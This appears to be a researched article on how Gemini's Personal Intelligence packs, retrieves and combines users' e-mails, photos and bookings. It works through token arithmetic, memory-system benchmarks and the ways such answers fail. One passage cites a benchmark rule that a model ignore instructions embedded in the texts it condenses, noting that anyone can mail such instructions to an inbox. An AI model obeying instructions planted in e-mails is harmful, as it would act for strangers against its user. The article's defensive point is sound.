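People using the "Thinking" or "Pro" models can tap "Answer now" if they don't want to wait, according to Venkatachary. Accounts conflict on which model then answers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds "Answer Now" Button To Gemini App* (2026) quotes a post by Woodward saying that the button stops Gemini from thinking and gives an immediate answer with the 3 Flash model. ARY News' *Google adds 'Answer Now' Button to Gemini to skip deep thinking* reports that Gemini keeps the model the user chose. Woodward runs the app, so his account is probably the better guide to how the button worked in January, though Google may have changed it since.

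Neither account covers what happens to a personal search still under way when the user taps the button. If Gemini hasn't yet found the hotel booking, it presumably has to ask which city the user means or give general advice. If it has found the booking, it could still use it, but might skip the search for past restaurant reservations and recommend nearby places that don't suit the user's taste.

Google had faced the same trade-off with Ask Photos. Early users wanted more photos, faster, for simple searches such as "beach" or "dogs". In June 2025, Google responded by showing results from its older photo search immediately while Gemini continued to work on complex questions in the background. Android Authority's *I hated Google Photos' AI search feature, but after the latest update* (2025) reports that the tool fell short over several months of use, but that the new version won the reviewer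 over. The same solution would be harder to apply to the restaurant request. Ask Photos can show rough results and then improve them, but Gemini cannot name a restaurant near the hotel until it knows where the hotel is.

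## How years of data are reduced to what the model can read

Even a good search can return more than the model needs. A search for past restaurant reservations might find thirty confirmations, each mostly cancellation terms and advertising. The system has to select which parts to give the model and in what form, a step Google calls context packing.

Venkatachary defines context packing as a technique that helps Google "dynamically identify and synthesize appropriate pieces of information into the working memory" of the model. He doesn't explain the terms, but "working memory" almost certainly means the context window, because he introduces packing as the way around that window's limit. Identifying information means selecting it, and synthesizing it presumably means condensing or combining it too. SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Personal Intelligence personalization tool for Gemini* (2026)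 describes packing only as finding and using the relevant subset of the data, and doesn't mention condensing or combining it.

He also describes a broader "context packing problem", which covers everything needed for Gemini to reason accurately over large and varied personal data in real time without compromising privacy.

According to Google's help page, Gemini may answer a prompt using summaries, excerpts and inferences from the user's e-mails, files, photos and transactions. If an e-mail is short or especially relevant, the "summary" may be the whole e-mail.

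*GACC-Bench* (2026) sets models much the same task. A model receives a text, a goal and a token budget, and has to keep the information most useful for the goal. It must stay within the budget, add no facts and ignore any instructions in the text. The last rule would be important for an inbox, since anyone can send an e-mail with instructions in it. Google has not published its own packing instructions or budget, or said whether the model that answers also does the packing.

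### How far the data exceeds the window

Venkatachary claims that e-mails and photos alone often exceed the one-million-token window "by orders of magnitude", which can be roughly tested with illustrative amounts. Suppose a user has 20,000 photos and 40,000 e-mails of 400 tokens, or about 300 words, each. *Media resolution*, Google's guide for developers, lists 1,120 tokens per image at the default setting for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4.

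| Data | Number of items | Tokens per item | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mails | 40,000 | 400 | 16 million |
| Photos | 20,000 | 1,120 | 22.4 million |
| Both | 60,000 | | 38.4 million |

This user's data would fill the window 38 times over, which is far too much to load but well short of the hundredfold excess that "orders of magnitude" implies. With the same e-mails, the user would need 75,000 photos to reach 100 million tokens.

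The total depends heavily on how one counts the photos. At the low-resolution setting, an image takes 280 tokens and the total drops to 21.6 million. But under the rule in another Google developer guide, *Understand and count tokens*, larger images are split into tiles of 768 by 768 pixels, and each tile counts as 258 tokens. A 12-megapixel photo of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels needs 24 tiles, or 6,192 tokens. By that rule the 20,000 photos come to about 124 million tokens, so the photos alone would justify Google's wording. The first guide is probably more reliable here because its figures are specifically for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. Venkatachary doesn't say how he counted.

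We can also check the claim against real data. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled about four years of personal data for *According to Me*, including 6,741 e-mails, 3,759 photos and 533 videos. They put the total at 2.25 million tokens, counting each photo or video as 300. At 1,120 tokens each, the photos alone would take 4.2 million. The original data was probably larger, since the researchers filtered out private and sensitive material.

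The data is too large for the model's context window in every version of the calculation. The hundredfold excess is plausible for people with very large photo libraries, but Google has not published figures on how many users have them.

### Packing the restaurant question

Suppose the system can use up to 2,000 tokens of personal data to help the user who wants restaurants near their hotel. That is tiny next to a million, but not unusual in research. *To Memories and Beyond* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested three memory systems that gave the model an average of 1,000 to 1,700 tokens per question. The items and sizes in the example below are invented.

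| Item found | Full size | What the model receives | Tokens used | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel confirmation | 400 | The whole e-mail | 400 | Nothing |
| Flight itinerary | 2,500 | An excerpt with the arrival time | 100 | A later change to the flight |
| Thirty restaurant bookings | 12,000 | "Often books seafood restaurants" and a few names | 200 | The dates |
| Receipt for a steakhouse gift card | 400 | "Bought a steakhouse gift card" | 50 | Who the card was for |
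| Photo of a meal on an earlier trip | 1,120 | The photo | 1,120 | Nothing |
| Hotel cancellation notice | 400 | Nothing | 0 | The fact that the booking is void |

The system has reduced 16,820 tokens to 1,870 but left out the cancellation notice, so the model will now recommend restaurants near a hotel where the user is no longer staying. The notice is easy to leave out because it has the same hotel name, dates and booking code as the confirmation, so it can look like a duplicate. It also doesn't mention restaurants. It matters because it shows that the confirmation no longer applies, which a system that scores each item separately would miss.

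The summary of the restaurant bookings is accurate but leaves out when they were made. If the user last booked a seafood restaurant four years ago and has since become a vegetarian, the model has no way to detect the change. The gift-card summary is also accurate, but it omits the receipt's birthday message to the user's brother. Without that message, the purchase looks like evidence that the user likes steak.

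One possible remedy is to change the summarizer's instructions. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), which is about financial texts, describes two instructions for a model summarizing within a fixed length limit. The simpler one is to include the most important facts. The other is to also keep the comparison, caveat or qualifier that a reader needs to interpret each fact. For the gift card, that would mean adding "for his brother's birthday", which takes only a few more tokens.

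The system could also use fewer tokens on the photo. Google lets developers choose a resolution for each image, and at the low setting this one would take 280 tokens instead of 1,120. The 840 tokens saved would be more than enough for the cancellation notice, though the model might no longer be able to read the menu in the background.

A written caption would take even less compute to process, but a generic one may not record whose things are in the picture. *Personal Visual Memory from Explicit and Implicit Evidence* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that marks a photo as pending when it can't tell, for example, whether a cat in it belongs to the user. The system checks the photo again as more pictures and conversations come in.

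Venkatachary lists missed cancellations, mixed-up dates and gifts mistaken for the user's own tastes among the known problems of Personal Intelligence. Packing could cause any of these errors, but so could a search that missed the right e-mail or a model that misinterpreted the facts despite having all of them. Google has not published how often each happens.

### What Google may work out in advance

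Gemini could learn that a user likes seafood in two ways. It could search the user's past bookings when a question comes in and infer the preference then, or it could look up an insight that Google had already drawn from those bookings and saved for it.

Venkatachary mostly describes the first way, in which the model searches and reasons in real time. Google doesn't say on its help page when it creates its insights about users and their relationships. But working out where someone has been from 20,000 photos would keep them waiting a long time for an answer, so Google probably does some of this work in advance.

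Deletions may take days to affect Gemini, which also suggests that it uses stored data. If it read only the live inbox, a deletion would take effect by the next question.

The delay does not show what Google keeps, however. Suppose a user deletes a hotel confirmation on Monday, and on Tuesday Gemini still gives the hotel's name. Gemini might be using a stored insight about the trip, or the search system might not yet have removed the e-mail from its index. Gemini might also have mentioned the hotel in an earlier chat, since deleting an e-mail does not delete anything from Gemini Apps Activity, the saved record of a person's use of Gemini. The user can't tell which from the answer alone. Google also doesn't say whether it stores insights as sentences, vectors or in another form, or how often it revises them.

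Stored insights are quick to use and can draw on a person's whole history, but Google has to create them without knowing what the user will ask. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) tests something similar on texts that are not personal data, cutting them to a quarter or a half of their length. Selecting sentences for a known question beat random deletion on that question in every test. On other questions about the same texts, the same selection scored within about two points of random deletion for a set of reading-comprehension questions, but beat it for a set of factual claims. LLMLingua-2, a compressor that works without seeing a question, did best on these other questions. An assistant therefore has reason to pack context afresh for each question rather than reuse what it packed for the last one.

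Zhou and colleagues tested how condensing personal data affects a model's answers. Seven people contributed 2,508 photos and videos from several years and described what was happening in them, how they felt and what they liked. The researchers turned this material into captioned conversations of about 123,000 tokens per person, short enough for a model to read in full. They then compared the model's answers when it read everything with its answers when it read what memory systems had condensed in advance and retrieved for the question. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini throughout and scored the answers out of 100.

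| What the model read | Tokens | Recalling facts | Inferring habits and tastes | Predicting choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 123,000 | 72.6 | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| Mem0 | 1,000 | 46.8 | 56.0 | 59.2 |
| MemOS | 1,100 | 54.0 | 58.8 | 58.4 |
| EverMemOS | 1,700 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 56.8 |
| EverMemOS's retrieved events with a new user profile | 6,000 | Not tested | 78.3 | 61.4 |

Condensing the history hurt factual recall most. Mem0 lost exact dates and quantities, and its score fell by more than a third. Condensing barely hurt predictions of what a person would choose, perhaps because these depend on broad patterns that survive a summary. This suggests that Personal Intelligence's stored insights are a reasonable basis for recommending a restaurant but a poor one for giving a booking date.

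The last row combines both approaches. The system retrieves events for each question and adds a profile that it has built up over time. To keep a passing interest from counting as much as a long-held one, Zhou and colleagues gave each item in the profile three scores:

support = 1 − e^(−n/a)

duration = 1 − e^(−d/b)

recency = e^(−r/c)

Here n is the number of times the item came up, d is the time between the first and last mention, and r is the time since the last one. The constants a, b and c control how quickly the scores change. Suppose a is 5 mentions and b and c are each one year. A liking for train journeys that came up ten times over three years, most recently six months ago, scores 0.86 for n, 0.95 for d and 0.61 for r. A pottery class mentioned once, last week, scores 0.18, 0 and 0.98. A simple average gives 0.81 for the trains and 0.39 for the pottery. The actual method gives more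 weight to whichever score varies most across a user's profile, then rescales the results to run from 0 to 1.

The benefit was smaller for Gemini. Gemini 3 Flash scored 77.0 on habits and tastes with the profile and 76.4 with the full history, and 59.2 on predictions with either. The profile used about a twentieth as many tokens as the full history. Removing the time-based scores made little difference, lowering Gemini's result by 0.3 points on habits and tastes and raising it by 1.2 on predictions. With only seven participants, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

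### Longer windows, plain retrieval and personal graphs

The most direct alternative to packing is a window large enough for all the user's data. Google Cloud's *Long context*, a guide for developers, recommends starting by putting all the material in the window. It describes summarizing, retrieval and filtering as older techniques that are still useful in certain cases. Personal Intelligence is evidently one of those cases. For the user with 38.4 million tokens of e-mails and photos, Gemini would need a window 38 times larger and would have to process every token to find one hotel.

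Irrelevant material can distract a model even when the whole history fits in its context window. When Zhou and colleagues gave models only the parts of the history that contained the answer, Gemini 3 Flash's factual recall rose from 82.6 to 85.6, while GPT-4.1-mini's rose from 72.6 to 85.5. The extra material therefore had little effect on Gemini, but the histories, at 123,000 tokens, filled only about an eighth of its window.

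Plain retrieval instead finds the items that best match the question, usually by dense retrieval, and gives them to the model without condensing them for that question. This avoids errors from summarizing at question time, but the model receives only a few items. Mei and colleagues allowed ten per question. On their hardest questions, which needed 6.3 pieces of evidence on average, their plain retrieval system found less than 40% of that evidence.

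The format of each item also made a difference. One version of the archive described each item in a sentence or two, while the other put the same information in labelled fields such as time, location and people or things present. On the main set of questions, the plain retrieval system scored 51.0 out of 100 with the fields and 42.0 with the descriptions. For packing, this suggests that dates and names are more useful in labelled fields than in sentences.

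Better retrieval would not prevent every failure. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested assistants on personal files in *HippoCamp* and concluded that most failures happen after an assistant has found relevant material. When asked about a user's weekly health routine, one assistant found real health records but reported the routine of the user's pet.

A personal knowledge graph represents ownership more explicitly. It stores facts as triples, each made of two things and the relation between them, such as "gift card – bought for – brother". If the system has extracted the relation correctly, it can follow the link from the card to the brother instead of inferring it from a receipt each time.

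*The EpisTwin* (Servedio, Aghilar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a graph like this from calendars, photos, notes, documents, calls, alarms and contacts. The system converts details such as a photo's time and date directly into triples. One model then captions the picture itself, and another extracts triples from the caption. The system also groups closely connected facts and summarizes each group. For example, it can work out whether Sarah Green called before or after the user got to work by comparing the time of the call with evidence of when the user arrived.

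The conversion to triples loses information too, because the photos are captioned before the user asks a question. Servedio and colleagues therefore kept the original photos. If the graph doesn't contain enough to answer a question, their system analyzes the relevant photos again, this time for details related to that question. It uses those details only in that conversation and doesn't add them to the graph.

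A panel of four language models rated 87% of the system's answers positively. That is encouraging, but the test had only 71 invented items and 100 questions, of which 63 needed a single app and only five needed more than two. Servedio and colleagues did not run a rival system on the same questions, so the results don't establish whether the graph did better than plain retrieval would have. They also report that long documents can produce enough triples to fill the context window, so a graph doesn't remove the need for packing.

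Mei and colleagues tested A-Mem, a memory system that normally links related items, with and without those links. It scored 44.8 with them and 46.1 without. Preparing the linked version took more than twelve hours, while the unlinked one took less than two. A small model with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) made the links, and a stronger model might have made more useful ones.

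*RUVA* (2026) presents a graph that stays on the user's device. It criticizes vector search because users can't see why it failed or correct it. In a graph, a user can in principle find a wrong fact and delete it. But a graph gathers a person's relationships and life events in one place, and *Personalized Graph-Empowered Large Language Model for Proactive Information Access* (2026) names privacy as a key limitation of building one.

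Google has not said whether Personal Intelligence uses a graph. A graph would suit its insights about users' relationships, but Venkatachary doesn't mention one.

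## How details from several apps become one answer

Once the right e-mails and photos are in its context window, Gemini has to turn them into an answer. Venkatachary says that Personal Intelligence has two core strengths, retrieving specific details through tool calls and reasoning across many complex sources, and that it often combines them.

A retrieved detail is a fact recorded in the user's data, such as the licence plate number in a photo. An inferred preference is a conclusion about the user that no single item states, such as a liking for train journeys. A user can check a retrieved detail by opening the item it came from, but that doesn't work for an inferred preference, which can be wrong even when every photo and receipt behind it is genuine.

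Retrieval and inference overlap a little in practice. Gemini can retrieve a plate number by reading it in a photo, but it also has to infer that the car belongs to the user, and the number is useless if that inference is wrong.

Most of Google's examples also need information from the public web. Five examples from Google's January post on AI Mode and its March post on the wider release divide roughly as follows, although Google doesn't label the parts.

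| Request | Retrieved details | Inferred preferences | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coat for a trip | Destination and dates, from a flight confirmation | Favourite brands and look | Chicago's weather in March, coats on sale |
| A family getaway | Hotel booking | A liking for ice cream, from selfies | Museums and ice cream parlours in the area |
| A meal during a layover | Flights and boarding time | Favourite foods | Gates, walking times, airport restaurants |
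| Fixing a broken device | Exact model, from a receipt | None | Troubleshooting steps for that model |
| A new hobby | None | A liking for reading and nature | Possible hobbies, such as poetry |

Three of the five need all three kinds of information, and a mistake in any one kind can make the answer wrong. If Gemini takes the wrong month from the flight confirmation, the coat it recommends will be from the user's favourite brand but far too thin.

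### The tyre shop story, claim by claim

Woodward's story about his family's 2019 Honda minivan contains four claims, which rest on quite different evidence.

| Claim | Source | Step of reasoning | What would make it false | How the user can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre size | Public specifications | Match the year, model and trim to a size | The wrong trim, or different wheels fitted since | Read the size on the tyre's sidewall |
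| Plate number | A picture in Google Photos | Pick out the family's car and read its plate | Another car, an old plate or a misread character | Open the picture, or look at the van |
| Trim | Gmail | Connect an e-mail to this particular van | An e-mail about a different van | Look for the badge or look up the vehicle identification number |
| All-weather option | Photos of road trips to Oklahoma | Go from past trips to future driving | The family flew, or won't go again | Ask which photos Gemini used and compare them with the family's plans |

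Any chatbot can find the tyre size, as Woodward writes, but only if it has the van's trim. He doesn't name the model, which is almost certainly the Odyssey, Honda's minivan for the American market. Honda's Canadian specification sheet for 2019 lists P235/60 R18 tyres for five trims and P235/55 R19 for the sixth, the Touring. The last number is the wheel diameter in inches, and an 18-inch tyre does not fit a 19-inch wheel. Honda's *2019 Odyssey Brochure* for the United States also lists 19-inch wheels for only certain trims.

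Gemini suggested tyres while Woodward was standing in line, but he doesn't mention the trim until he reaches the counter. Gemini may have already found the trim in Gmail when it gave the size, or it may have assumed the more common size. Woodward doesn't quote the size, so we can't tell which.

The plate number is the easiest claim to check, but checking it means walking back to the van, which Woodward wanted to avoid. Gemini could choose the wrong car. According to Google's 2024 description, Ask Photos starts with the cars that appear often in a user's photos, and these could include a neighbour's car that is always parked outside the house. An old photo may also show an outdated plate if the family has since moved to another state.

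Woodward doesn't say which e-mail helped to identify the trim. A garage invoice with the vehicle identification number would be enough to confirm it. A dealer's quote would be much weaker evidence, since people often ask about several trims before they buy one.

The all-weather suggestion takes the most reasoning. Woodward doesn't set out how Gemini got from the Oklahoma trips to all-weather tyres, but a plausible chain has five steps:

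1. The family took the photos in Oklahoma.
2. They drove there.
3. They went in this van.
4. They will make the trip again.
5. The weather on the way calls for all-weather tyres.

If each step had a 90% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the whole chain would be right only 59% of the time. The location and date of a photo support the first step but are weak evidence for the second, because a family that flew and hired a car would have photos from the same places. A picture of the van at a motorway rest stop would be much stronger evidence for the second step.

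Gemini also suggested an option for daily driving, so a mistake here would matter less. Woodward knows how often his family drives to Oklahoma, so he could ignore the all-weather option if it didn't apply.

Google advertised a shorter version of the same request, "Recommend tires for my car," in a launch-day post on X, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable (2026). According to the post, Gemini can use connected apps to work out the car's make and model and the types of trips the user takes. This makes it more likely that Gemini could have identified Woodward's van without his help, although an advertisement is weaker evidence than a test.

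Woodward says that Gemini will "try to" reference or explain what it used, and that users can ask for more if it doesn't. They can do this for all four claims. AI Mode will soon have an icon under each tailored response that shows the context it used, according to Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026). A list of sources is enough to confirm the plate number. For the tyres, it can confirm that the photos exist, but only the family can say whether Gemini's conclusion is right.

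### An overnight train, some books and a bag

Woodward also used Personal Intelligence to plan his family's spring break. Gemini analysed the family's interests and past trips in Gmail and Photos, avoided tourist traps, and suggested an overnight train journey with specific board games to play on the way. The suggestion combined retrieved details of past trips, the family's inferred interests, and public information about the train and the games.

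Woodward doesn't say what in his data pointed to a train. The family might have taken one before, or might like long journeys and games. Past trips are also ambiguous, since a family that has taken two sleeper trains may want a third or may have had enough of them. "The family's interests" also belong to several people, so if most of the evidence comes from one parent's inbox and photo library, the plan may suit that parent best. The user can check the timetable and fares in a few minutes, but has to ask the rest of the family whether they like the idea.

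The book example depends almost entirely on inference. Google's launch-day prompt was "Suggest a few books I might enjoy based on my interests", and its post promised books that match the user's current interests, so Gemini has to distinguish present interests from old ones. Ten searches about beekeeping last month should probably count for more than forty from 2021, but the recent searches would be misleading if the user had been researching beekeeping for a relative or for work. Retrieved details, such as receipts for books the user already owns, play a smaller part. The user can easily check that a recommended book exists and covers the subject, but they have to read it to find out whether Gemini correctly predicted that they would enjoy it.

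In Google's March shopping example, someone wants a bag to go with their new shoes. Gemini uses the person's recent purchases and preferred brands and styles, and can pick out bags with metal parts that match the gold of the shoes. It retrieves the detail about the gold shoes, infers the person's taste in brands, and finds the bags for sale in public information.

Almost everything in that answer depends on the shoes. If the receipt gives only a product code, Gemini has to look up the colour on the shop's website. If the user has returned the shoes or bought them for someone else, a bag that matches them is no use. The user can check this quickly because they know whether they have gold shoes. An error about brands is harder to notice, because the results could still look reasonable if Gemini left out a brand the user would have liked.

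### Connecting the same person, trip or object

Gmail may hold an invoice for an Odyssey, while Photos has pictures of a minivan and the user types "my car". Gemini has to recognise that all three refer to the same vehicle, because the apps don't share a single entry for "Woodward's van".

Database designers call the basic operation a join, which combines records that share a value but come from different places. *Recursive Question Understanding for Complex Question Answering over Heterogeneous Personal Data* (2025) covers questions about a person's calendar, mail, workouts and social media. It lists joins among the operations such questions require, along with grouping, aggregation and matching conditions on time. A single question can involve hundreds of relevant pieces of information.

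An assistant can reliably link two items when both contain the same unique identifier. If a garage invoice and a photo both show the same plate number, they almost certainly concern the same car. Booking codes, order numbers and e-mail addresses work the same way. Most personal data lacks such identifiers, so the assistant must rely on descriptions, dates and places. "Silver minivan" is enough to identify the vehicle for a family with one car, but not for a family that replaced one silver minivan with another.

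Details about people are harder to connect than details about cars. Mei and colleagues illustrate their test of personal assistants with a question in which the user asks for the moments when "Grace" was being sneaky. Grace is a pet, and the assistant may have to learn the name from an e-mail before it can look for the right animal in the photos. Another of their examples is "the gift I bought for mum during our trip to Japan". To find it, an assistant has to identify the user's mother, work out the dates of the trip, find the purchases made between those dates and decide which one was for her. A mistake in either of the first two steps leads the assistant to the wrong purchases, even if it gets the rest right.

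The Contacts connection could help with the first step if the user has saved their mother under "Mum", because the entry would link that word to a name and an e-mail address. Face labels in Photos can likewise link the word to pictures of her. Gemini may already have the link from insights Google draws about the user's relationships.

Dates can connect a trip across apps when locations are missing. Mei and colleagues describe an assistant that takes an event's dates from an e-mail, retrieves the photos from that period and then checks which ones fit the place in the question. This works well for a week abroad, but less well for an evening when the user went to a concert and then to a restaurant.

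A photo linked to the wrong place can lead an assistant to a wrong answer. In one example, a user took two photos of a meal within minutes of each other at Café Bohème, a restaurant in the Irish town of Sligo, but faulty location data labelled one of them with the name of a kebab shop, Pasha Kebab. When Mei and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the relevant evidence and asked where the user had eaten a very nice meal of beef and fish, it answered Pasha Kebab. An assistant that had first grouped the photos as one meal would have had two names for the same place, and a reason to check the food and the room before choosing between them.

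### Putting events in order

Each item in a person's data can have several dates. A booking email, for example, has the date it arrived, but it may also give the dates of a stay and an earlier deadline for free cancellation. If an email says "next Friday", Gemini has to count forward from the day the sender wrote it. It also has to compare every date with today's to determine what is still to come.

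Google's layover example shows how an answer can depend on which time Gemini uses. A traveller lands at 13:10, and the next flight boards at 14:30 and leaves at 15:10. It takes 10 minutes to get off the plane and 15 to walk between the gates, which leaves 55 minutes for lunch before boarding. If Gemini counted to departure instead, it would get 95 minutes and might recommend a restaurant with table service. The traveller would then miss the start of boarding, even though every time Gemini used was correct. Gates can also change at short notice, so a live airport page is a better source than the confirmation e-mail.

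The items Gemini needs may be far apart in time. In the harder set of questions that Mei and colleagues wrote, the earliest and latest pieces of evidence for a single answer were 226 days apart on average and 933 days apart at most.

### When two sources disagree

A traveller receives a hotel confirmation on 2 March for a stay starting on 14 May. On 20 April, they move the trip to 21 May in Google Calendar. In early May, they ask Gemini when the hotel is expecting them.

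Changing the date in the traveller's calendar doesn't change the hotel booking, so Gemini should look for more evidence before trusting the newest item, which gives 21 May. A revised hotel confirmation for 21 May would settle the question. A new flight for 21 May without a revised hotel booking would suggest that the traveller had changed their plans and forgotten to tell the hotel. In that case, the most useful answer is that the last confirmation still gives 14 May and that the traveller should contact the hotel. If Gemini finds nothing more, it should give both dates and say where each comes from.

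The right source also depends on the question. If the same traveller had asked which week they would be away, the calendar would be the better source, because it records their plans. Always favouring the same app would produce a wrong answer to one of the two questions. Google has not published rules for settling such conflicts.

Mei and colleagues tested an easier conflict. They asked GPT-5 how much the user had paid for hotels on a recent trip to Portugal, and supplied both an early booking confirmation and an e-mail with the updated invoice. The right answer was €842.97, but GPT-5 used the figure from the booking, added €408 and €445.26, and answered €853.26. The search had not failed, because GPT-5 had received the invoice. The invoice was both the newest item and the most authoritative, since it recorded the final charge, so choosing a source by either date or authority would have led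 to the right answer. GPT-5 had the best overall results of the models they compared, though the newer models that now run Gemini may do better.

Preferences conflict in a different way, and Zhou and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, an old signal contradicts a recent one, as when a person was vegan two years ago and went to a barbecue last week. The assistant has to decide whether the person has changed, and one barbecue is weak evidence because vegans go to barbecues too. In the second, several preferences of the same kind are all true, as when someone likes both hotpot and sushi. The assistant has to judge which suits the occasion, and discarding either preference would lose useful information.

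### From repeated behaviour to a preference

An assistant that infers preferences from photos should count separate occasions rather than photos. A hundred pictures from one weekend in Oklahoma are evidence of one trip, while five pictures from five different years may be evidence of five. Counting photos is an easy mistake to make because people take many photos of unusual events and hardly any of the things they do every day.

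Repetition shows a habit but not the reason for it. The family may keep going to Oklahoma because they love the place or because the grandparents live there. The reason doesn't matter for choosing tyres, since the van covers the same roads either way, but it would matter a great deal if Gemini used the trips to recommend a holiday. Woodward's warning about a parent who is often at a golf course only because of his son is also about mistaking the reason for a habit.

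Behaviour is better evidence of a preference when the person had a choice. Someone who takes the same train to work every day may have no car, but someone who books an overnight train on a route with cheap flights probably likes trains. A booking confirmation records only what the person chose, while their search history may show that they looked at flights first. This is one of the clearer advantages of connecting several apps, because the purchase and the rejected alternatives are usually in different ones.

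In Google's hobby example, Gemini infers one preference from others. It suggests poetry to someone who enjoys reading and nature, even if they had never thought of it and nothing in their data mentions it. This suggestion is more likely to be new to the user than one based on a past purchase, but it is also less likely to interest them, since many people who like novels and hiking don't care for poems.

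Photos alone can be a good basis for predicting choices. Zhou and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the participants' original photos and videos with their dates and places, first with conversations based on the participants' own descriptions and then without. Without the conversations, its score for inferring habits, tastes and reasons fell from 74.8 to 62.4 out of 100, while its score for predicting choices rose slightly, from 59.2 to 61.4. The researchers think the conversations contained conflicting signals that the model could not weigh properly, while the pictures gave a broad view of how each person lived. The study had only seven participants, so the small rise may be due to chance. The larger fall makes sense because pictures rarely show why someone did something.

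### When a second source adds evidence

Finding the same information in two apps can make a conclusion more reliable, but that depends on how the second item came about and what Gemini is inferring.

The standard way to calculate this is Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form uses odds:

odds after = odds before × P(new item if the claim is true) / P(new item if the claim is false)

P stands for probability, and both probabilities must account for what the assistant already knows. If the new item is equally likely either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same.

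An example with invented numbers illustrates the rule. An assistant finds a receipt for running shoes and estimates whether the user bought them for themselves or as a gift. From the receipt alone, it might put the odds at 4 to 1, or 80%, that the user bought them for themselves. A delivery notice from the shop leaves the odds unchanged, because the shop would have sent it in either case. The assistant then finds a photo of the user running in those shoes. If such a photo is ten times as likely when the shoes are the user's own, the odds rise to 40 to 1, or about 98%.

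The same photo adds much less evidence for other claims. The receipt already almost proves that the user bought the shoes. The photo says little about whether the user likes the brand, because it and the receipt concern the same purchase, though a picture of the shoes worn thin after two years would be some evidence. A photo of the paper receipt adds nothing to any of these claims unless the assistant may have misread the original.

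An error can look well supported when one app copies it from another. Google Calendar can create an event automatically from a booking e-mail. If the hotel put the wrong date in the e-mail, the event will have the same wrong date, so the match is not evidence that the date is right. A second item is more useful as evidence if it could have come out differently when the first was wrong. An airline's flight confirmation is better evidence than the calendar event because a different company produced it, but it is not fully independent of the hotel booking, since the traveller may have typed the same wrong week into both websites.

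Counting duplicates can also make a preference seem stronger than it is. The profile system that Zhou and colleagues built compares each new conclusion about a user with those it already holds, and labels it new, a duplicate, an update or a conflict. This prevents the profile from listing the same preference twice, but the support score still counts every mention. With the constant again set at five, a second mention raises the score from 0.18 to 0.33. If the system treated a receipt and a photo of the same shoes as separate mentions, it would count one purchase twice and nearly double the score.

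An online shop may send four emails about one pair of gold shoes: an order confirmation, a dispatch notice, a delivery notice and a review request. Google has not said whether the Personal Intelligence engine groups such emails into one purchase before Gemini reasons about them. Without that step, Gemini could count the shoes as four separate purchases.

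## How reliably it finds and combines the right details

In his January 2026 paper, Venkatachary mentions "rigorous internal testing" but gives no results or accuracy figures, so readers can't tell how often Gemini finds the right e-mail or gives the right answer. Two people who tried the feature have described what worked and what didn't, and researchers have measured how well similar systems answer similar questions.

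Gemini can get an answer about a hotel stay wrong in three ways. It may fail to find the booking. It may misread the booking, for instance by mistaking the cancellation deadline for the arrival date. Or it may get all the user's details right but recommend a nearby restaurant that closed last year. Searching the user's email better would fix only the first of these errors.

### What two users found

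Johnson (2026), in *Gemini with Personal Intelligence is awfully familiar*, reviewed the feature for The Verge in late January. Gemini now checked her e-mail or calendar when a question called for it, where before she had to ask. It recommended books that suited her, drew up a plan for her lawn, put reminders in her calendar and saved a shopping list. When she wanted to take photos in neighbourhoods she might not know, it worked out from her data that she used to live in Ballard, a district of Seattle, and left Ballard out.

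She had more trouble with the places it did suggest. Gemini put one restaurant in the wrong neighbourhood, sent her to a café in a building that doesn't have one, and recommended a T-shirt shop that Google Maps listed as closed. For a bike ride, it gave her a link to a route it had supposedly made in Google Maps, but the link opened different directions. She checked and re-prompted so much that using Gemini began to feel like more work than it was worth.

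Johnson concluded that Gemini could now do "the personal stuff reliably". Her test supports this for errors she could easily see, such as a mistake about her old neighbourhood. She would probably not notice if Gemini missed an e-mail that should have changed its advice.

In the second test, on 2 April 2026, an angel investor who writes the blog Tremendous gave Gemini three tasks and graded the results.

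| Task | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flight number for a trip to Tokyo | Named Japan Airlines and Narita airport, but the flight was with United to Haneda | F |
| Find photos from a family visit to Kentucky | One photo, of the square in Elizabethtown | A |
| List the company founders the investor e-mailed most a year earlier | A list in about 30 seconds, which would have taken the investor at least half an hour | A+ |

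The flight error is the surprising one, because a single confirmation e-mail should be enough to answer the question. The post doesn't show where Gemini got Japan Airlines from. It may have missed the United confirmation and guessed, or it may have found an e-mail about another trip. The investor also doesn't say whether Gmail was connected then. If it wasn't, Gemini couldn't look up the booking and should have said so.

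The two successes are harder to check than the failure. The investor had forgotten most of the founders on the list, so they could easily have missed an omission. They also thought, but weren't sure, that the Elizabethtown photo was the only one they took. The high grades are therefore better evidence that the results were useful than that they were complete.

Both tests are small and date from the feature's first three months, before Google moved the app to newer models. They show that certain errors happen, but not how often.

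### Four larger tests on personal data

ATM-Bench is a test that measures a system's error rate on questions with known answers about the archive of e-mails, photos and videos that Mei and colleagues assembled. People wrote the questions by hand, and about 30% of them need more than one piece of evidence.

Three other tests cover related tasks. *PhotoBench* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether systems can find particular photos in real people's albums. *Life-Bench* (Hu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, consists of questions about AI-generated photo histories of invented people. *Setoka* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses invented people but covers a wider range of records, including calendar events, payments, messages and viewing history.

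| Test | Data | Questions | What the system has to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATM-Bench (Mei and colleagues) | 11,033 real e-mails, photos and videos | 1,038 | Dates, amounts, lists and short answers |
| PhotoBench (Xu and colleagues) | 3,582 photos from three real albums | 1,188 | The matching photos |
| Life-Bench (Hu and colleagues) | 2,479 generated photos in the histories of ten invented people | 11,811 | Answers about people, events and patterns |
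| Setoka (Zeng and colleagues) | About 16,000 records of 23 types for ten invented people | 14,261 | Facts, events, habits and personality traits |

The four papers test research systems that do the same kind of work as the Gemini app, not the app itself. Testing these systems makes it possible to tell whether an error came from a failed search or from a misreading.

### How often a search misses something

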